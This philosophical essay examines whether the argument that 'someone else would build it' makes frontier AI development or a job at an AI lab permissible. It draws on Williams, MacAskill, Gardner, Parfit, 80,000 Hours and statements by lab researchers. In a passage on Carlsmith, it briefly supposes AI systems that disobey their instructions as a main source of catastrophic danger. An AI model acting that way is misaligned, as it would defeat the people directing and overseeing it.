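# Does "someone else would build it" make frontier AI development permissible?

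## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

The replaceability defence is the claim that an act is not wrong if someone else would have done it had the agent not. Politicians have long used it to defend arms sales. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said in July 2002 that if the country closed its defence industry, someone else would supply the arms. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short essay against the argument, begins with this remark. People at frontier labs, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time, say that the technology might kill everyone. They explain that they build it anyway because others would build it without them.

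In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that, according to Coxon, his colleagues carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

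The reasoning is older than OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk answered that this was probably worth a conversation. The two men co-founded OpenAI that year. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) also quotes it but omits "anyway", although the argument depends mostly on that word.

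Musk himself is developing the technology he warns about. His complaint describes dangers "ultimately leading to the extinction of humanity", and according to Fortune (2026) he told the jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Musk "is creating a company that is in the exact same space", referring to xAI, which he launched in 2023, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.

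Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, gave the defence its best-known wording when he left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported the remark alongside Hinton's regret about his life's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related point in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a decision not to build "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and in the same sentence he called building too fast reckless.

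### Three premises, two versions

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. If I do not build it, someone else will.
2. The result would then be no better than if I had built it, or would be worse.
3. An act that leaves no one worse off than they would otherwise be is not wrong.

So building it is not wrong.

Premises 1 and 2 are predictions about companies and governments that evidence could refute. Premise 3 is a moral principle, so no forecast about the AI industry can support it.

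Most speakers don't know enough to justify the word "will" in premise 1. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) discusses employers who use the line to wear down a mathematician's objection, and recommends hearing it as "someone else *might*". It also points out that the employer's line has an equivalent in logic, its reversed form "If no one else does it, you will", and that an employer who put it that way about a nuclear bomb would convince nobody. The point about "might" stands, but the reversal is less damaging to AI labs than it looks, because the equivalence does not hold in general for claims about what people would do in other circumstances. A lab can consistently believe that its rivals would build if it stopped, and also that it would stop if every rival did.

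The "or" in Premise 2 joins two different arguments. In the no-difference version, the outcome would be the same without me. Hinton's remark is a pure example. In the safer-builder version, the outcome would be worse without me, because my replacement or rival is more reckless. Altman's email is an early and rather thin example, since he gives no reason why Google would be the worse builder. Amodei states the safer-builder version outright in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that by building carefully and starting a "race to the top" on safety, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

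In June 2026, Anthropic came close to using both versions of the argument about one lab pausing alone. Quartz (2026) reports that it argued such a pause would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation the moment requires, which is close to saying the pause would achieve nothing. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports a stronger warning, that a unilateral slowdown could backfire and reduce overall safety if less cautious actors kept going. Only the stronger claim gives a lab a reason to build, because if a pause merely achieves nothing, the lab has no reason to prefer building to stopping.

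The two versions depend on different facts. The no-difference version holds only if someone else would build roughly the same technology, at about the same time and with the same care. It does not require the builder to be better than its rivals. A defender of the safer-builder version can admit that leaving would slow the field down, provided that the remaining developers would be dangerous enough. But that defender must show that the rivals are more reckless and that adding a competitor does not speed them up.

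Some invented figures show how the versions differ. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a lab builds and 2% if it stops and nobody replaces it. An equally careful replacement would bring the chance back to 10%. If replacement is certain, the lab's choice doesn't affect the risk. If replacement is only 80% likely, stopping gives a risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, so building adds 1.6 percentage points and the no-difference version is false. If catastrophe means everyone dies, the added risk is an expected loss of roughly 130 million lives.

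If the replacement is more reckless, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, stopping gives a risk of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 2% = 12.4%. Building then lowers the risk by 2.4 points, even though replacement is still uncertain. On these figures, the safer-builder version holds whenever replacement is more than about 62% likely. It can also fail where the other version succeeds. If an equally careful rival is certain to step in, building doesn't lower the risk, as the safer-builder version requires, but it doesn't raise it either.

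The moral premises also differ. A lab that lowers the total risk may still cause a disaster that kills people whom its rivals' systems would not have killed. Those people are worse off than they would otherwise have been, so premise 3 does not cover them. The safer-builder version therefore also needs a lesser-evil justification, which holds that causing some harm is permissible because it prevents a much greater one.

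### Wrong, harm and blame

An act is wrongful if it is morally impermissible, all things considered, and harmful if it makes someone worse off. An act can be one without being the other. Opening a bakery that takes half of an older bakery's trade harms the older bakery's owner but is not wrongful. Driving home drunk is wrongful even if the streets are empty and nobody is harmed. Likewise, it would be wrongful for a lab to gamble with everyone's lives, even if no harm resulted.

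"Worse off" also needs a baseline, the alternative course of events with which we compare the act. If a thief eats a colleague's sandwich at noon, and a second thief would have eaten it at five past, the owner has lost a lunch compared with that morning, but only five minutes' possession of it compared with what would otherwise have happened. Premise 3 uses the second baseline. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012), a thesis on career choice, does too, measuring a decision's consequences by how they differ from what would have happened without it. That is a sensible measure for someone choosing where to do the most good. It is much less clear whether it also settles what a person may do to others, since few people would excuse the first thief.

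The most important distinction here is between a justification and an excuse. A justification is a reason that makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a passer-by smashes a car window to free a child on a hot day. An excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that was still wrong. In *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, Bruno (2022) gives the example of Iggy, who stirs two spoons of sugar into a friend's coffee without knowing that someone has poisoned the sugar. On what Bruno calls the Standard View, Iggy did the wrong thing but is not at all culpable. Bruno's other examples include a grocer who sacks a good employee because gangsters threaten to beat him up.

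Whether the replaceability defence is a justification or an excuse matters to outsiders. If it is a justification, developers are doing no wrong that protesters, courts or legislators could prevent. If it is only an excuse, outsiders may still step in, much as a guest who knew about the poison could knock Iggy's cup off the table without thinking Iggy wicked.

Hinton used the word "excuse", though one word in an interview is weak evidence of what he meant. He also had a better excuse, which was ignorance, like Iggy's. He said in 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to be 20 to 50 years away. That excuse does not depend on what anyone else would have done. Developers who put the chance of extinction above one in ten cannot use it.

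Replaceability may well affect how much people blame one another. *If not me, then who?* (*Cognition*, 2024) models such judgements by simulating how likely the outcome was to differ if someone else had been in that person's place. The model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. The essay on arms sales takes the opposite view of how people ought to judge, holding that someone who does a bad thing is no less responsible just because another person would have done it. The psychological prediction and the moral claim can both be true, but neither would show that an excusable act is permissible.

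Bruno himself doubts that the border lies where the Standard View puts it. He borrows a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. Even if C is in fact the cure, few people think that Jill ought to prescribe it. She ought to prescribe A. What people ought to do therefore seems to depend on their evidence, and by that standard Iggy did nothing wrong.

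Suppose an AI lab has good evidence that a rival would take its place, but the evidence turns out to be misleading. If permissibility depends on the facts, the lab acted wrongly but has an excuse, whereas if it depends on the evidence, the lab may have a justification. The lab would need to have examined the evidence, because a hunch that "someone will do it" is not enough for either an excuse or a justification.

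Moral theories disagree about premise 3. Consequentialists hold that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, so an act is right if no available alternative would have turned out better. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure outcomes by welfare. Such a theory can support the defence, and the philosopher Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question about it, allowed that where an injury is inevitable it may be an open question who brings it about. The essay on arms sales denies that consequentialism supports the defence, on the ground that consequentialists condemn any act with a bad consequence whatever others would do. That misdescribes the usual theory, which compares an act with its alternatives. Non-consequentialists think other things matter too, such as people's rights, their consent, and the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Some add a concern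 for the agent's own integrity, as Bernard Williams did with his case of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research. The essay's own example is more convincing than its claim about consequentialists. Three young men come upon an old man alone, and one of them is set on robbing him and will not listen to the others. If one of the other two robs him instead, hardly anyone would call the robber innocent.

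### Employees, labs and states

Replacement means something different for each agent who relies on the defence. When an employee leaves a lab, another applicant may take the job, and the lab carries on. When a lab stops, its customers, staff and investors may go to a rival. When a state holds its companies back, another state's companies may catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. Amodei, speaking for a company, reasons about states in the same way when he refers to "authoritarian powers".

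Even if the defence works for an agent at one level, it may not work for an agent at another. A lab might have thousands of qualified applicants for every post while its competitors would need a year to match its work. Its engineers would then be easy to replace, but the lab would not. The engineers, unlike the lab's founders, also face the question of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed by someone else. An engineer is helping with whatever the lab is doing, even if a new recruit would do the job identically.

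### The assumption about risk

Both sides of the dispute assume that, without the defence, it would be wrong to impose a serious risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it. Most of those people will never work at a lab, own shares in one or have any say in what it trains. When Coxon resigned, he complained in part that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop systems that carry this risk.

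Someone who thinks the risk negligible doesn't need to argue that someone else would build it, because they see little harm to excuse. That person may be right. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) grants that sceptics may be correct and that some or all of the dangers he describes may never materialise. But being unsure whether a risk is real is different from being confident that it is negligible, and a developer who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance cannot consider the risk negligible.

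Amodei's case rests on more than replacement. He also thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely, and he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise would make little sense from someone who relied only on the no-difference version, because if others would build the same thing anyway, learning that it could not be safe would give a lab no reason to stop. An appeal to the benefits of AI is a separate argument, and it would have to justify the gamble even if there were no rivals.

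## George the chemist and the employee offered a job at an AI lab

An engineer who takes a job at a frontier lab decides whether she or someone else will do that job, not whether the lab will exist. Philosophers have argued about choices like hers since 1973, when Bernard Williams told two short stories in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a book in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams attacked it.

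### George and Jim

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridgement for students, Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health rules out some jobs. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George replies that he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still be there if George refuses. The job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. According to a *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*, George's wife doesn't object to the research.

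Jim is in the central square of a small South American town, where twenty terrified people stand tied up against a wall. The captain in charge explains that they are a random group of inhabitants. There have been protests against the government, and he is about to kill them as a warning to other protesters. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he does, the others go free. If he doesn't, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives and the other villagers beg Jim to accept the offer.

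George and Jim could both say that if they refuse, someone else will do it and cause more harm, so both cases fit the safer-builder version of the replaceability defence. The cases differ in who gets hurt. The captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, so Jim makes nobody worse off and saves nineteen people. If George works slowly, some weapon may arrive later or not at all, but nobody could identify the people he saved, and his research might lead to the death of someone who would have survived if the other man had done the work.

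Utilitarians would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and they would regard both answers as obvious unless the case had some further special feature. Williams wrote that in George's case "the utilitarian solution would be wrong". He called Jim's case "different, and harder", and supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about it, but he objected that nobody could find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions. If Jim shot the man without considering that this made him, and not Pedro, the killer, he would have reached the right answer but overlooked something that mattered.

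### Negative responsibility and integrity

Williams traced the utilitarian answers to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. The doctrine follows from judging acts by their outcomes alone. If only the number of deaths matters, it can't matter in itself whether a man dies because Jim pulled a trigger or because Jim declined to. On this view, if Jim refuses, he is responsible for all twenty deaths, and if George refuses, he is responsible for whatever extra weapons the zealot produces.

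Williams objected that other people's plans would then settle what I must do. George would have to do weapons research because another chemist is eager to do it, and if that chemist chose different work, George's duty would vanish. Williams wanted to preserve the difference between my killing someone and someone else's killing them as a result of what I do. He thought this difference depended on whether the killing came from my projects or the other person's, rather than on the familiar distinction between acting and standing by.

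A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* asks whether a duty to send money to people in a famine depends on whether drought or government graft caused it. Most people would say it doesn't, so the duty to relieve an emergency doesn't seem weaker when wrongdoers created it. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks other people's wrongs are none of their business. It is less damaging in George's case, because a donor can relieve the famine without joining in the graft, whereas George can hold back the weapons programme only by working on it. The handout also suggests that a consequentialist could explain the difference we feel between Jim and Pedro as a difference in blame. If Jim refuses and twenty people die, he may have acted as wrongly as Pedro but from better motives, so his scruple would excuse his refusal without justifying it.

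Williams's other objection concerned integrity. People have what he called commitments, to a person, a cause, a career or an institution, and may build their lives around them. A utilitarian can count George's opposition to chemical weapons as one source of satisfaction to weigh against others, but for George, it is the source of his decisions. Williams wrote that to demand that George set it aside whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it is "an attack on his integrity". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains, he used the word in its literal sense of wholeness, not to praise George for honesty or moral purity. He was also not asking utilitarians to include integrity as another good in their calculations.

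### Whether George may accept

If Williams is right about integrity, it might follow that George acts wrongly if he takes the job, or only that he may turn it down. The defence fails in the first case but succeeds in the second, because it only has to establish that George may take the job.

Williams's wording leaves both readings open. The utilitarian solution is that George *should* accept, and someone can reject that while thinking he may either accept or refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, saying that Williams denied that either man would act wrongly by doing as the utilitarian says. That is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of his sentence about George, but his argument better supports the weaker conclusion that George need not accept. He called it absurd to demand that a man step aside from his deepest commitments, and a demand can be unreasonable even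 if complying with it would not be wrong.

Integrity also depends on what a person happens to care about. The zealot has no commitment against chemical weapons, so making them leaves his integrity intact. If integrity were what made the work wrong, the scrupulous chemist would do wrong by taking the job and the zealot would not, which is backwards. What makes weapons research wrong must involve the people armies use the weapons on. Likewise, an engineer's lack of worry about extinction doesn't make it permissible to build dangerous AI.

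Critics of George say that he is being self-indulgent, because he avoids taking part in the work while other people suffer when the weapons arrive sooner. Jonathan Glover took up this complaint in a 1975 reply. Williams had foreseen it in Jim's case, as the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness". He answered that the charge adds no new consideration, because it depends on Jim viewing his own feelings as a utilitarian would. If shooting is the best act before anyone counts Jim's feelings, then by utilitarian standards his horror at it is irrational and deserves little or no weight. But someone who doubts utilitarianism has no reason to view his own feelings that way.

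Williams also imagined a society in which most people are prejudiced against a small racial minority that does nobody any harm. If the majority's discomfort counts, removing the minority might increase total well-being. A utilitarian can avoid that result by refusing to count feelings that are irrational by utilitarian standards, but would then have to ignore George's horror of chemical weapons too.

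The reply works against people who use the charge to argue for utilitarianism, but it doesn't clear everyone who refuses. If George refuses because he can't bear to see himself as a weapons scientist, he is thinking about himself, and people who will one day be downwind of the weapon could reasonably complain. If he refuses because of what the weapons do to people, he is thinking about them, but he still has to explain why the zealot's faster progress doesn't trouble him more.

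### The charity worker and the oil engineer

The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Williams forty years later, defending people who take jobs they have doubts about. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he asks which careers are best for someone who wants to help others. He sets aside what people are obliged to do, so his conclusions can't settle whether a job is permissible, but several of his arguments are relevant to it.

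His main character is Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity in the developing world and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, and if Sophie doesn't take this one, someone slightly less good at it will take it and save nine. Her taking the job therefore saves only one extra life a week. Her replacement rate, the share of her contribution that others would supply if she withdrew, is 90%.

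She could instead take a job at $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it. The person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have given away very little, so nearly all the good her donations did would be extra. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good this way as by working for a charity. Her money could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He then doubles the result because half the good of her own charity work would have happened without her.

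MacAskill then turns to jobs that do harm. In his example, the best-paid career open to Sophie is engineering at a petrochemical company. Her work would add to climate change, but so would her replacement's, and she might cause fewer emissions because she cares about them. If we asked the world's poorest people what they wanted her to do, he argues, all who were well enough informed would ask her to take the job, because they might gain from her donations or her care over emissions and would not risk losing anything. He compares her with Jim, and contrasts her with a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five.

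This is a better argument for taking the job than any the older chemist gave George, because it starts from the people who would bear the harm. Someone who may one day breathe the gas has good reason to want George in the laboratory instead of the zealot. But she would choose George only because those are her two options. She would rather there were no weapons laboratory at all, and preferring George doesn't mean she consents to the danger either man would put her in.

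The argument also works only if the same people are at risk whoever takes the job. MacAskill accepts that this is often not the case. A trader whose speculation makes the price of wheat swing will hurt different poor people from those her replacement would have hurt. He thinks she may still have good reason to take the job if the harm is an unintended side effect and her donations do far more good. He compares this with bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, but concedes that it does not seem right to kill 100 civilians in such a raid to save 101 others. Extinction fits his argument unusually well because it would kill everybody, so a lab worker who raised or lowered the chance of it would do so for every person alive.

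MacAskill tests objections to taking harmful jobs against two historical figures. Oskar Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for Nazi soldiers. He used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill says that anyone who objects to such jobs because of the harm must explain why Schindler acted well, and that anyone who objects on grounds of integrity must explain why Engels did too. He adds that many graduates have not yet formed commitments as deep as George's, and that some commitments rest on a mistake. For example, a campaigner who hates oil companies for harming the climate has no reason to hold on to her disgust if joining one would help the climate.

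Engels's example is a good answer to the idea that integrity forbids working inside something one opposes. Schindler's example is less useful to lab employees than it seems, because it fits a researcher who joins a lab and does bad work on purpose, and most applicants don't plan to do that.

MacAskill excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, and lists the hit man, the concentration camp guard, the drug dealer and the child trafficker. He treats work in the arms industry as merely "controversial". Yet the replacement argument applies to guards as well as engineers. If the post would otherwise go to a crueller man, the prisoners would prefer the kinder one. MacAskill answers that the moral reasons against such careers are much stronger, that hardly any decent person could go through with one, and that trying would discredit the idea of giving. These answers are plausible, but they mean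 that something other than replacement decides which jobs are off limits. A lab employee who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone therefore has to explain why her job is not off limits too.

MacAskill later took a stricter view. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he co-wrote for 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation he helped found, advises against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even for people who believe that someone would replace them. Its guess is that some jobs, including weapons development, do too much harm, though it still makes an exception for emergencies such as Schindler's. In its view, people who take harmful jobs for good reasons tend to overlook the damage to their reputation and character, and the encouragement they give to others who will take such jobs and donate nothing. They also overrate the good they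 will do, and the article urges particular caution where the job brings money, status or influence.

They also think, roughly, that many ethicists would allow someone to violate a person's rights if the benefits were about 100 times the harms, though 10 times would be enough for some and 1,000 times too little for others. Where the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. A job at an AI lab does not fit neatly under either threshold. The danger is a side effect of the work, but they count lack of consent as a reason to turn a job down, and the people exposed to the danger have not consented to it.

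### Solzhenitsyn and the arms dealer

MacAskill looks at what would change if George took the job. Many people who would refuse it think instead that they don't want to be part of the work. The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a simple, courageous man refuses to take part in the lie, which may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Gardner (2007) begins *Complicity and Causality* with this remark because he is puzzled by how the lie could come through someone if it is coming whatever that person does.

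Gardner, a legal philosopher, concludes that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a causal difference to it. A principal commits the wrong, and an accomplice contributes to it through the principal. If I pay a hitman to shoot my enemy, only the hitman is the killer, even though I caused him to do it. If I lock my toddler in the house without food and go away for a month, I have killed her. If I fail to stop someone else from poisoning her, I haven't killed her, but I may be an accomplice in her killing.

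Help that turns out to be unnecessary is a problem for this account. Suppose I lend a burglar some tools and he uses them, but he would have got in without them. My help has not led to an extra burglary. Gardner compares this with the arms dealer who says that somebody else will sell the weapons if he doesn't. The number of arms deals may well be the same with or without him, but Gardner argues that the dealer has still added his own deals and subtracted his competitors'. He cannot simply cancel these out, because he has to answer for his own deals in a way that he does not have to answer for theirs. He can point to their deals to justify his own only if he sells arms *in order to* prevent them from selling, which is clearly not why dealers who use this defence sell arms.

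Gardner agrees with Williams that I stand in a special relation to my own acts, since they are mine to justify or excuse, but he denies that I should therefore care more about avoiding my own wrongs than about preventing other people's. He believes that preventing wrongs is everyone's business, whoever commits them. If kidnappers threatened to torture a hundred people to death unless he did the same to one, he thinks that only obeying would be justified. His account therefore leaves room for the safer-builder version, provided that the person who relies on it is acting for that reason.

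George needs the money. If he takes the job for the salary and mentions the zealot only when his friends complain, he is in the same position as the arms dealer, but he may have a justification if he takes it to slow the research.

Someone could object that motives have nothing to do with permissibility and perhaps affect only how much we should blame someone. Two chemists run the same experiments with the same results, one for the pay and the other to keep a zealot out. The people at risk couldn't tell them apart, and it would be odd if only one of them were allowed to do the work. This is a good objection for a single act such as Jim's, but a job lasts for years, and a motive affects what someone does over that time. Unlike the chemist who came for the pay, one who came to slow the programme down has a reason to leave if he finds that he is speeding it up.

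Complicity also requires a wrong for the employee to contribute to. Gardner allows that a group can be the principal and its members accomplices, so on his account an engineer may be complicit in what her lab does. Whether the lab as a whole is justified is a separate question, but if it is, she isn't an accomplice to anything. If it isn't, Gardner would still let her offer her own justification before calling her an accomplice.

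### The next-best hire

The older chemist had reason to want a man like George, who would do the research without enthusiasm, but AI labs look for people who will do the work well. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) discusses the argument that taking a slightly harmful job makes no real difference because so many others have applied for it. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument is weak because, although hiring is imperfect, an offer is some evidence that the candidate will do the work better than the next person on the list, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse.

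MacAskill's figures show why. Suppose Sophie becomes a capabilities researcher, whose job is to make AI models more powerful, and does ten units of work where the next-best hire would do nine. Her net contribution, which was one unit of good at the charity, becomes one unit of harm at a lab whose research does more harm than good. The fact that someone else would have done most of the work makes her contribution smaller, but doesn't turn it into a benefit. George might do three units where his replacement would do nine, so he would prevent six units of harm by taking the job.

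There may also be no next-best hire. 80,000 Hours thinks the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies suggest a shortage of talent. If there were a 30% chance that Sophie's post would stay empty without her, the expected difference she makes would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units, nearly four times as much as before. Even if the lab is sure to find someone else, that person might go to a rival lab if Sophie took the post, and the industry would then gain a researcher. 80,000 Hours concludes that more talent means more work gets done and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would get done anyway. This is close to Solzhenitsyn's view, and Gardner's account of complicity is one way to defend it.

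Some people argue that a single researcher hardly matters. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. The adviser thinks that what a safety-minded person would learn from a capabilities job could easily be worth more than that. 80,000 Hours does not rule this out but is wary of it, since people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts. A tiny share of an enormous risk can also still be large. If one researcher's work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be about 8,000 lives.

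### Safety posts and capabilities posts

So far we have assumed that Sophie's work would be harmful, but that depends a good deal on the job. 80,000 Hours singles out jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk: research on alignment, interpretability (working out how a model works internally), some governance work, and security to stop anyone from stealing the models. It thinks some of these are among the most useful jobs anywhere, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, because lab staff have access to stronger models and more computing power than outsiders. In the vast majority of jobs, from research on bigger models to sales and human resources, people mainly help the company succeed and speed up its progress. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structures a great deal.

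In a safety job, doing ten units of work where a replacement would have done nine is a gain. The gain may well be bigger, because these jobs require rare skills and labs find them hard to fill. People who take them don't need the replaceability defence for their own work, and they hope that nobody else would have done it as well as they do.

It can be hard to tell which kind a job is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely regarded as an alignment technique. It has helped developers control their models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field, since a model that does what people want is more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but reports that people disagree strongly about which research does.

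In its 2024 revision it also said that work after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, was less likely to hasten transformative AI. Two years later that advice looks dated. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent reinforcement-learning run, which would come after pretraining, without rigorously understanding the system's mind.

People can also drift from one kind of job to another. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that suggest other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk. It warns that colleagues may change a new employee's opinions for reasons she would not endorse, and that the pay makes it hard to leave. MacAskill raised similar worries about idealists in banks, and suggested that they announce their intentions publicly so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. An employee who took the job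 to make AI safer may satisfy Gardner's condition on her first day, but if five years later she stays in the same role for the shares, she has lost her justification.

### One researcher leaves and another joins

The defence is especially hard to make for Coxon's job. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious than OpenAI. He had therefore already tried the safer-builder version of the defence as an employee, by doing the same work for a more careful company.

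In the posts announcing his resignation on 8 September 2026, Coxon contrasted his two employers. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought a company would need extraordinary confidence that there was no better option before trying to solve alignment at speed. He was optimistic about agreements among American labs to slow down. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions.

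That question adds an option that George did not have. Williams considered whether George's choice might matter as an example, and decided it wouldn't because George's position was not public enough. A researcher who leaves a leading lab and says why may have a public enough position. Someone else can do Coxon's research, but a replacement would not have made his statement. News agencies carried it around the world, and Hubinger replied to it publicly.

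The resignation is no evidence that Anthropic's pretraining slowed down, and Coxon could have called for different conditions without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, had asked the American government to support a coordinated slowdown, and many of them presumably stayed in their jobs. Coxon's better reason for leaving was that, if pretraining more powerful models was as dangerous as he believed, he added to the danger every day that he did it well.

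Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, had joined Anthropic ten months before Coxon left. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, he explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He believed there was a "double-digit" percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing that or playing an important part in it. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that none had an adequate plan for avoiding it.

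He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also wrote that this was "not a decisive crux" for him, provided that his own work there did good. In a footnote he gave the main reason it might not, which is that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. He believed that a particular job could outweigh this. He acknowledged that whether taking such a job is permissible is a further question, and there he relied on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some of the people he knew at AI companies were right to be there. The post offers little to persuade readers who don't share that intuition.

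Carlsmith's case for taking the job depends on his being hard to replace, because he thought his background suited him to it especially well. He did not argue that someone else would do the job if he turned it down, and he raises that kind of argument only when he discusses the companies. He wrote that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. He added that people can use this reasoning badly, as when someone says that others will build it anyway and wants to be part of the action. Gardner objected to the arms dealer for much the same reason.

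Carlsmith raised several objections to his own decision. One was that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions would do little to prevent. He replied that systems that obeyed badly chosen instructions could also cause a catastrophe, and that the document might matter in ways he could not yet foresee, for instance by making it harder for people to misuse AI to seize power. He also worried that joining would signal more trust in Anthropic than he felt, and published his doubts partly for that reason. He accepted that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that he was adding to the problem.

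One reader commented that the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could have worked for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith had written that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking. This omission matters because people who turn down a safety job at a lab seldom have to give up working on safety. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, think tanks, universities and nonprofit organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. George's friend had one job to offer him, and George had children to support. An applicant with the skills that frontier labs want can usually find other work, and has to compare the lab job with that work as well as with what the next-best hire would do.

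## Whether an act can be wrong when the harm would have happened anyway

Suppose a lab is right that if it stopped tomorrow, someone else would build the same system just as soon and with just as much care. The no-difference version of the replaceability defence then needs only premise 3, the claim that an act is not wrong if it leaves no one worse off than they would otherwise be. Philosophers usually test this claim with cases of two murderers in which either one alone would have killed the victim.

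### The counterfactual account of harm

Much of Premise 3's appeal comes from the counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a version of this account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though he admitted that it departs from ordinary speech. In his example, you can save either one man's life or another man's arm. If you don't save the life, a bystander certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. You ought to save the arm, because the first man will live either way.

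In another of his cases, a hundred miners are stuck in a flooding shaft, and four people can raise them by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten others by herself. She should go, because the other four can save the miners without her. Dividing the credit equally among all five would make staying look better, since her share would be 20 lives, but ten more people would die. Anyone deciding where to help should therefore ask what others will do.

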